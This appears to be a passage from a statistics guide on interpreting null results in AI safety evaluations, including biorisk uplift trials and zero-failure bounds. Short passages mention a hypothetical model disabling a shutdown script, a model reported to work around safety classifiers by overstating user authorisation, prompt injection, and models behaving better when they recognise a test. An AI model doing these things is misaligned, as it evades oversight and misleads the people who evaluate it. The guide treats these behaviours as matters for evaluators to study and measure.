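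Power is informative when it is calculated for an effect size chosen without reference to the observed result. The 500 questions gave only about 49% power to detect a 3-point gap, so the evaluation was about as likely to miss such a gap as to find it. Zhang and Yang similarly list the minimum detectable effect beside each exclusion bound, and they calculate it from the standard error, not the observed effect. For the test on 33 proposals, the minimum detectable effect was 0.59 standard deviations, which shows that the test was too small.

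High power does not make a non-significant result evidence of no effect. Suppose the evaluators had used 1,040 questions, which give 80% power to detect a 3-point gap, and again found a gap of 2 points. The result would not be significant (p = 0.06), but the 90% interval would run from +0.2 to +3.8, which includes the 3-point gap. Once the data are in, the interval is more informative than any power calculation because it uses the gap the evaluators found.

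### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the data are five times as probable under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2, the Bayes factor is 5 in favour of hypothesis 1. Unlike a p-value, it can favour the hypothesis of no difference, which is why Hoekstra and colleagues used Bayes factors to reanalyse null results in medicine.

"A and B differ" does not predict anything until the evaluators specify a prior for the size of the gap. One simple choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation that reflects how large they expect the gap to be. The table shows how strongly three of the results above favour a gap of exactly zero, for three such priors. Figures below 1 favour a difference.

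| Result | Standard deviation of 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, gap of 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 questions, gap of 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 5,000 questions, gap of 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 500 questions, the evidence is weak whichever prior the evaluators use. In the second row, the same data give anything from almost no evidence to fairly strong evidence, depending on the prior. A wide prior puts much of its probability on large gaps, so a small observed gap makes the hypothesis of a difference look worse. An evaluator can therefore support "no difference" by choosing an unrealistically wide prior. Evaluators who use Bayes factors should fix the prior in advance and report results for a few others.

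The margin in an equivalence test is also a choice, but it is easier to discuss with the people who will use the result. They can usually say whether a 3-point difference would matter to them, while few have an opinion about the standard deviation of a prior.

These Bayes factors also measure evidence that an effect is exactly zero, which, as Patra and Jha stress, is not the same as evidence that it is negligible, the subject of the equivalence test. In the last row of the table, the Bayes factors under the first two priors favour a difference, but the difference is too small to matter. Most decisions about AI models depend on whether an effect is negligible. A Bayesian can answer that directly by calculating the probability that the gap is within the margin. With a prior that makes all gaps equally likely, the 500 questions give a 74% probability that the true gap is less than 3 points in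 either direction. The evaluators might find this probability more useful than "undecided".

### Checking that the evaluation could have found an effect

Even a narrow interval around zero can mislead if the treatment never took place or the measure could not detect its effect. A manipulation check tests whether the treatment took place as intended. For example, Zhang and Yang disguised the titles of research proposals in one experiment so that a judge would not recognise them. Recognition fell from 29% to 3%, so the disguise worked. The non-significant result must have another explanation, and they say the experiment had too little power.

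In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) studied a tool that transcribes interviews recorded on cassettes in the 1970s and 1980s. The tool's operator gives the AI model some context, including the speakers' names, a short biography and a list of local terms. The researchers predicted that this context would reduce the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. They pre-registered the study and tested 19 cassette sides with and without the context.

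For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the median change was +0.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to +1.0, p = 0.57). The team had not registered an equivalence margin, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot claim equivalence. For Google's gemini-2.5-flash, the interval ran from −2.5 to +7.0, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

The result might not be significant because the context never reached the models. To check this, the team traced the context through the software and confirmed that each request included it. They also reconstructed the prompts for all 420 records and found that every length matched the log. They then looked for signs of the context in the transcripts, and in one interview the railway term "hostler" appeared only when the model had received the list of terms. The log had stored only the length of each prompt, so they could not prove that every word was correct,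 and they now recommend storing a hash of the full text.

The team then checked whether a benefit would be visible in the overall error rate. With the context, gpt-4o-transcribe's error rate on words from the list of terms fell from 23.7% to 22.0%. But those words made up only 4.6% of the transcripts, so the improvement lowered the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The context may well help with the words it is meant for, but an average over all words would hide this. The team did this analysis after seeing the main result, so a new study would have to confirm the finding.

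A further check weakened the null result. The main study had transcribed each recording only once under each condition. When the team ran four of the cassette sides five more times, the effect of context on gpt-4o-transcribe ranged from −10 to +25 points across runs. The interval of about one point either side of zero therefore describes one set of transcripts and is weaker evidence of how the tool would perform on average.

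Cochran and colleagues audited the software because the result surprised them. Researchers who check only surprising or unwelcome results will find more faults in those than in others, so it is better to include the checks in the plan.

A positive control applies the measure to a case where an effect should appear, to test whether the measure can register one. Ferrara trained a model to report changes to its internal activity and ran it through the same procedure. The model was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Ferrara also trained a simple classifier to detect the changes from the models' internal activity. It was 96% accurate for one model and 75% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The changes were therefore detectable in the models' internal activity, and the procedure could register a correct report.

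That control was a very strong effect, however, and a measure that detects a perfect performance might still miss a small effect. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* used a more demanding comparison. It included a design already known to differ in kind from the others and found that that design's prediction error was 0.033 lower, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The main margin was 0.03, so the measure could detect differences about as large as the ones that mattered.

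The choice of measure can also matter more than its precision. One of Ferrara's models always said that nothing had changed, so its answers carried no information. But its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered its activity, and distinguished altered from sham runs with a score of 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A report that the model "cannot detect changes" would have been too broad, because the null result applies only to the yes-or-no answers.

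The invented shutdown study needs both kinds of check. If the model never opens the files that describe its replacement, it gets the same information in both conditions, and a gap near zero is not evidence about self-preservation. The evaluators could record how often the model opened those files and, in a separate set of runs, ask it afterwards what the files contained. They could also instruct the model to disable the shutdown script in 50 extra runs, to confirm that it can and that their program flags it. If the program misses half of those cases, the main study will underestimate interference in both conditions, and a true gap of 5 points will appear as 2.5.

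## Null results in studies of AI and biological risk

Some of the most closely read null results in AI safety come from studies of whether models help people create biological weapons. In January 2024, OpenAI published a test of whether GPT-4 improved people's written answers to questions about the subject. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit tested whether newer models helped novices do laboratory work. Neither study reported a significant overall benefit, and some people drew conclusions from them that go well beyond the data.

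### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each of the four resulting groups had 25 people.

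Each person worked through five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had involved GPT-4. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
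| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, one for each combination of measure, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant. If the correction covered all 50 tests, a difference needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. With 25 people per cell, a single test at the 0.05 level has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.001 level, its power to detect the same effect is about 24%. OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects.

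The summary nevertheless says that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". "At most" sets an upper limit, and a non-significant result cannot support one without a confidence interval. "Mild" is also questionable, because a footnote says the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The footnote does not specify a group, but it probably means the experts, whose gain was larger.

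If so, readers can estimate how large the effect was. With 25 people per cell, a one-sided t-test reaches the 0.05 level only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of that size means the average expert with GPT-4 outscored about 68% of those without it. The 90% interval for the gain would start just above zero and could extend to nearly 1.8 points, twice the estimate. Nobody had decided in advance whether a gain of 1.8 points would count as mild.

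Bloomberg stated the claim more strongly, reporting that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. The study had measured the accuracy of written answers, and OpenAI says that information alone is not enough to create a threat.

### Testing Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the results should worry readers more than comfort them. He mainly objected that the Bonferroni correction was inappropriate because the study had one obvious question, whether access to a model makes people more accurate. He would have tested total accuracy once, without a correction, and called the result significant.

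He is right that the researchers could have added up each person's accuracy scores and run one test, instead of splitting the data 50 ways and correcting for the split. He is also right that 25 people per cell were too few to show that GPT-4 had no important effect.

Even without the correction, the result is exploratory and only suggests that GPT-4 helped experts. OpenAI does not mention a primary outcome fixed in advance, and Marcus chose total accuracy among experts from ten overall comparisons (five measures in two groups) after seeing the results. Accuracy was the natural choice, so correcting for all ten would probably be too strict. Marcus recommends a follow-up with more experts and a single pre-registered test.

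Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among experts the count was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks. Marcus compares this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin flips are independent, whereas the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the more able experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

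The size of this problem depends on how strongly a person's scores on different tasks are correlated. The table gives the chance that all five comparisons would favour GPT-4 if it had no effect, ignoring ties.

| Correlation between tasks | Chance that all five favour GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 (3%) |
| 0.2 | 1 in 13 (8%) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 (17%) |

Even a weak correlation is enough to push the result above the 0.05 threshold.

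Marcus also points out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach 8 out of 10 on one of the tasks. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 in the internet group. A one-sided exact test, which counts the ways that five successes could fall between two equal groups, gives a p-value of 0.17. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. If one more person in the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would have been two. Marcus picked this task from five, which makes a large ratio less surprising.

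He reads the results as showing that experts benefit and students mostly do not. The design cannot support that comparison, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent much of their time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from the difference between the groups.

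Marcus also says the researchers named neither their test nor their p-value. They did name the tests in an appendix, but the footnote about total accuracy gives no p-value. They deserve some credit for including the footnote, since it gave critics the evidence to challenge the headline.

### RAND's red teams and other small studies

RAND, a research organisation, published a similar null result in the same month. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 teams of three people to plan biological attacks in four scenarios. Some teams had a chatbot as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Graders found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, and none of the plans seemed likely to work.

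According to Walsh, RAND concluded that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He suggests this overstates the result, because the study tested only planning. The sample was also very small. Each team produced one plan, so the study had about 15 independent results, spread over four scenarios and three kinds of access.

Partway through the study, RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models, because other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The new team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND took this as a sign that the make-up of a team matters more than access to a model. That may be true, but one team added midway is weak evidence, and its score could equally suggest that the other teams did badly because they did not know how to use the chatbots.

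Studies of hands-on laboratory work were even smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, employees with no laboratory experience worked with either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone. Before 2026, published studies of this kind had at most ten participants or were short. With five people in each group, even four successes in one group and one in the other would give a one-sided exact p-value of 0.10.

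### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial by the nonprofit Active Site, the one whose result the superforecasters and virologists tried to predict. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

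The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which used harmless materials and together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value was 0.759.

The p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped. In such a test, the p-value is usually above 0.5 when the AI group does worse, so 0.759 does not make the null result stronger than 0.3 would have.

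The trial followed most of the practices that earlier sections recommend. The team registered its hypothesis, primary outcome and test before participants started, and its full analysis plan before any analyst knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

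The two groups also differed in how much they used AI, so the null result can't be explained by a lack of difference in AI use. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Only four people in the internet group reported using AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### Why the trial had too little power

The team planned for 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. This required about 75 people per group, and they recruited slightly more. But they had based the calculation on assumptions about each of the three tasks, and the assumptions for two of them were badly wrong.

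| | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The study's planners expected AI to help most with molecular cloning, but it seems to have helped least there. Hong and colleagues write that the success rate for cell culture without AI was much higher than anticipated, but it was within three percentage points of the rate assumed in their power calculation. The more surprising result was that novices found the other two tasks so hard.

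With so few successes, only a very large effect could have reached significance. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 out of 77 (17%). Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success (raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% if it tripled them (raising it to about 17%). These power calculations are informative even though the team made them after the results, because they do not rely on the observed effect.

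The smallest effect of interest in the earlier invented novice study was 5 points. This trial would have needed more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as it had, to detect a rise of that size (from 6.6% to 11.6%) with 80% power in a one-sided test.

### Changes made before unblinding

The team changed several rules after registering the trial. On the second day, it eased the standard for moving on from the introductory pipetting task because so few people had passed it. It also relaxed an intermediate milestone in molecular cloning before anyone had submitted a sample.

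The most important change came after the eight weeks were over, when the team cut the threshold for success at virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it reliably. Virus production is one of the three core tasks, so this changed the primary outcome after all the data had been collected.

Changing the success threshold like this would be a serious problem in most studies. Here the people making the decision did not know who had used AI, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either group. The staff also based the new threshold on what they could achieve themselves, which did not depend on the comparison. Blinding prevents deliberate or unconscious favouritism, but a different threshold can still change who counts as a success. With nine successes in total, reclassifying two or three people could change the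 comparison between groups. The most useful disclosure would give the primary result under both thresholds.

The team also replaced the registered test, a z-test based on the normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test, because the approximation is unreliable with so few successes. The change was right and did not affect the conclusion, since the original test would have given a p-value of about 0.64.

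### What the trial excludes

The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The interval excludes the 21.6-point gain that the trial was designed to find and the 15-point gain implied by the forecasters' medians. It does not exclude a gain of 5 points, and neither does the 90% interval, which extends to about +5.4.

Under the rules for the invented novice study, the correct sentence would therefore be the third in its table: "The trial did not settle whether the model increases success by 5 points or more." The data are also compatible with AI lowering novices' success by several points.

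When the effect is expressed as a ratio, however, the 95% interval includes the planned effect. The planners expected success to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, and the interval extends to 2.62.

| Possible effect of AI | As a difference | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planned effect (18.8% to 40.4%) | +21.6 points: excluded | 2.15: not excluded |
| Forecasters' medians (12% to 27%) | +15 points: excluded | 2.25: not excluded |
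| A rise from 4% to 9% | +5 points: not excluded | 2.25: not excluded |
| No effect | 0 points: not excluded | 1.0: not excluded |

Both columns are correct, because doubling the number of successes adds only a few points when hardly anyone succeeds. The first interval excludes a rise from the observed 6.6% to 17%, a gain of more than 10 points, so multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 overstates how much AI might raise success. The highest ratios fit the data only if the true success rate without AI is lower than 6.6%, which is possible because only five people in that group succeeded.

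The difference shows how many more novices would succeed with AI in these conditions, and the trial gives a useful upper limit on that number. The limit is harder to apply to other conditions. For example, someone planning an attack might have more than eight weeks. If the extra time raised the success rate without AI to 20%, and AI doubled it, the gain would be 20 percentage points. The trial did not exclude a doubling, so it cannot rule out a gain of that size over a longer period.

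### The secondary results

| Task | Difference with AI | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 | 0.290 |

The most promising result was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

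These results are suggestive, but weaker than the p-values make them look. Restricting the analysis to people who kept attending loses some of the protection of random assignment, because AI might have affected who stayed. The analysis of speed uses the same successes, so it is not independent confirmation. The team also chose not to correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each measured a different skill. With a Holm correction, the smallest of the four p-values would have to be below 0.0125, so 0.025 would not be significant.

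That choice is the opposite of OpenAI's and easier to defend, because Hong and colleagues named a primary outcome in advance and reported the others separately. Readers can therefore see which result the trial was designed to test. Since the primary result was not significant, the others are best treated as exploratory. An uncorrected result can still be a useful warning sign in a safety study, as long as nobody presents it as a finding.

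In their discussion section, Hong and colleagues go too far when they write that AI "did improve cell culture performance". They also misread one of their own null results. Among people with AI, they found no significant relationship between how much someone used it and success at cell culture, and concluded that heavier users "did not perform better". But they estimated that each standard deviation of additional use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship.

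The team also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step. A better analysis compared how far people got on each task and gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helped novices make progress, even if few of them finished.

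### The Bayesian estimate

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the results for each task inform the estimates for the others. The model also allows for differences in participants' skill. The team reports that it built the model after seeing the results.

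| Estimate | Ratio of success with AI to success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval is a confidence interval and the other two are credible intervals. The first and last have the same upper limit by coincidence, since they estimate different quantities using different methods.

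The model's estimate for the core tasks is above 1, even though the AI group had one fewer success, because that group did better on four of the five tasks. The model reasonably treats the shortfall as mostly bad luck. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI increases success on a typical new task.

The abstract gives only the last of the three ratios, 1.42, which describes a single task of average difficulty. A reader could easily mistake it for the effect on making a virus from start to finish. The two effects differ because gains on separate tasks multiply. If AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, it would make success at all three almost 2.9 times as likely. The model's estimate for the actual core tasks is much lower, but those include molecular cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse.

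The paper describes the upper end of this interval as "excluding" larger effects, but if the model and its priors are right, there is still a 2.5% chance that the effect on a typical task is more than 2.62-fold. This estimate also assumes that future tasks will resemble these five, and five is a small sample to support that assumption.

### How people described the result

The abstract concludes that models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures. That is accurate if "substantially" means by 7 points or more, but the abstract does not define the word, so a reader who considers 5 points substantial will be misled. The discussion section's claim that access to AI "did not improve completion" is too strong, although the same sentence notes that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show.

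The nonprofit's announcement is better. Active Site writes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison. This matches the interval for the difference. However, Active Site puts the success rates of 5% and 7% next to a "best estimate" that AI multiplies success by between 0.69 and 2.4, without saying that this range comes from the Bayesian model. Readers will assume that the range is the margin of error on the two percentages, which is wider.

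Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a piece for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI "did not produce a significant effect" on completing the core tasks. He says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That is reasonable, because most forecasters had expected a gain of more than 7 points, and the trial is good evidence against a gain that large.

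Other writers tried to explain an absence of uplift that the trial had not established. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) correctly state that success rates "did not differ significantly", but their title, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, assumes there was no uplift, and they go on to investigate why the models "failed to uplift" people. They also describe an argument in which some people thought the result confirmed the importance of hands-on skill and others blamed the limitations of the models, though both sides assumed there was no uplift.

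The most misleading headline erred in the opposite direction. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* reports a secondary outcome and omits the comparison group, 55% of whom succeeded without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The article does mention the main result, but many people will read only the headline.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) takes a more useful approach and reads the trial alongside a computer-based study of novices published in the same month, which a later section covers. Somebody who had only two sentences for the laboratory trial could write:

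Four of 77 novices with AI and five of 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 7.

These sentences leave out the p-value and lose nothing important.

### What the trial says about newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Participants got access to GPT-5 only around the fifth week, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Righetti counts four new frontier models released during the trial. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had already replaced the tested models.

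The upper limit of about 7 points therefore applies only to those models and to people with four hours of training in using them. The result for the internet group should stay useful for longer. Righetti argues that the trial was valuable partly because experts had disagreed about how well novices could do without AI, and a later trial can use that baseline to plan its sample size.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, provide the best evidence so far that newer models might do better. They studied the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the molecular cloning task. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of them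 correct, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of molecular cloning, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original figures suggested that 12 of the 56 people with the right materials (21%) succeeded at the hands-on work, while the new figures suggest 12 of 29 (41%). Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to, and bad advice explains more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that newer models respond better to badly written prompts.

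As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with the 16% who did and the 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly note that the others might have failed for a different reason. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

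Better advice in a replayed conversation may not make novices more successful. Models had already beaten experts on biology benchmarks before the original trial began, yet the trial produced a null result. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models people use now, and the reanalysis is a good reason to run the trial again.

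Righetti recommends repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare, although he expects later ones to be quicker. A repeat with the same design and number of participants would again have too little statistical power, unless the new models had a much larger effect. One solution is to make each participant's progress the primary outcome and keep completion of all three tasks as a secondary outcome. Almost everyone would then contribute information, instead of only the 6% who finish. However, partial progress is a less direct measure of danger, so the team would have to decide before the trial how much extra progress would be worrying.

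## When a safety decision rests on finding nothing

Significance tests make it hard for researchers, who usually hope to find an effect, to claim one by mistake. But a developer testing whether its model helps people make weapons hopes to find no effect. The tests let the developer keep assuming there is none until the data show otherwise, and a small study seldom produces enough data to do that.

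A false negative is also much worse than a false positive, which only leads the developer to put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model. After a false negative, the developer releases a dangerous model without those safeguards, and people could die. The 0.05 threshold, however, limits only the rate of false positives.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

Suppose 7% of novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks using only the internet, which is close to the rate in the Active Site trial. Suppose also that a harmless model leaves that rate unchanged and a dangerous one raises it to 12%. A regulator could pass a model unless a trial finds a significant increase. Or it could make "the uplift is at least 5 percentage points" the null hypothesis and pass the model only if the trial rejects it. The table shows roughly how often each model would pass under each rule, using one-sided tests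 at the 5% level.

| People per group | Usual rule, harmless model | Usual rule, dangerous model | Reversed rule, harmless model | Reversed rule, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 78% | 25% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 56% | 52% | 5% |
| 450 | 95% | 18% | 90% | 5% |

Under the usual rule, a developer with a dangerous model can improve its chances of passing by running a smaller trial. The reversed rule, which is the non-inferiority test from an earlier section, removes that advantage. It also gives a developer with a harmless model a good reason to run a large trial, because the developer has to show that the model is safe.

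If the true success rate is s in both groups, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power to exclude a gain of m needs

n = 8.56 × 2s(1 − s)/m²

people in each group, where 8.56 is the square of 1.645 + 1.28 (before rounding). With s at 7%, the numbers are:

| Gain to exclude | People per group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 110 |
| 5 points | 450 |
| 2 points | 2,800 |

The first figure is rough, because only three or four people in each group of 50 would succeed. All four figures also assume the model gives no help. If it raised the success rate by 2 points, excluding a 5-point gain would take about 1,400 people per group.

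### Would anything ever pass?

One objection is that small studies would block most releases, even of harmless models. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the Active Site trial, a harmless model would have a 33% chance of passing a test that requires ruling out a 5-point effect. Few developers could recruit 900 people for every new model. They also lack the time, since companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to Righetti's piece for METR.

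This is a good argument against applying a 5% error rate to every decision. But a regulator can instead choose the error rate that gives the lowest expected cost. Suppose a trial has 150 people per group, and the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. The expected cost has two parts:

- 0.2 × the chance that a dangerous model passes × the cost of releasing it
- 0.8 × the chance that a harmless model fails × the cost of needless safeguards

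The table gives the total, counting the cost of needless safeguards as 1.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | If releasing it costs 2 | If releasing it costs 10 | If releasing it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 4.16 |

The best of these three error rates is 20% in the first case, 5% in the second and 1% in the third. The costs and the 20% are guesses, but a regulator who always uses 5% is also guessing them, without saying so. The developer should not choose the costs alone, because it pays for needless safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

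A developer can also respond to a failed test by releasing the model with stronger safeguards instead of blocking the release, so a false alarm does much less harm. Righetti adds that some decisions are reversible. If a later trial finds a problem, a developer that has kept its model's weights private can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Published weights cannot be taken back, so a developer should need stronger evidence before releasing them.

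### No failures in 200 runs

Tests for bad behaviour often have no comparison group, and evaluators just count failures. Suppose they run a model 200 times and see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which for 200 runs is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound.

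A rate of 1.5% sounds low, but across a million uses it would mean 15,000 failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures the bound allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(These bounds are one-sided. The two-sided Wilson interval for 200 runs extends slightly further, to 1.9%.)

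The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a model that fails once in every 1,000 runs would still complete 200 runs without a failure 82% of the time. A single failure in the 200 would raise the upper bound to about 2.35%.

Some behaviours that developers care about are rarer still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and a related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test with 200 runs would miss a behaviour that rare at least 98% of the time.

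### Independent and representative runs

The 1.5% bound requires 200 independent runs. If the evaluators ran 20 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 20 independent results and the bound is 14%. Earlier sections corrected for this by estimating how similar the results within each group are, but that can't be estimated from 200 identical results because they contain no variation. The evaluators would have to take the estimate from other models or behaviours, or write 200 different scenarios.

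The runs must also resemble the uses the bound will apply to. If 1% of real sessions last many hours, and the model misbehaves in a fifth of those and in no others, a million sessions would contain 2,000 failures, but a test made up of short sessions would never find one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing scenarios more likely to elicit misbehavior than ordinary use is. The bound will then be conservative, provided the scenarios include the conditions that cause failures in real use.

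An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, who look for inputs that work and try again when they fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's success rate as 99.79% against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 330 attempts. In some other tests, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attack within a set limit.

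Finally, evaluators can count only the failures they notice. If their scoring detects half of them, the upper bound doubles to 3%.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they cannot correct a test that understates the model's ability. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to do its best. One of Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 involves designing RNA sequences, with tool use limited to two hours. The model did better on every measure when it had 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Repeating the two-hour test would have made the estimate of the lower score more precise without showing that the model could do better.

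Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, so Anthropic ran several of its weapons tests on an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it is a more serious problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

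Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount a good result. If 43% of 200 clean runs were uninformative and the evaluators discarded them, the upper bound would rise from 1.5% to 2.6%. Even that bound may be too low, because a model might recognise exactly those scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave. The remaining runs would then be the ones that gave it no reason to misbehave. Adding more runs would not solve this, since a model that always behaved well when tested could pass three million of them and still be dangerous.

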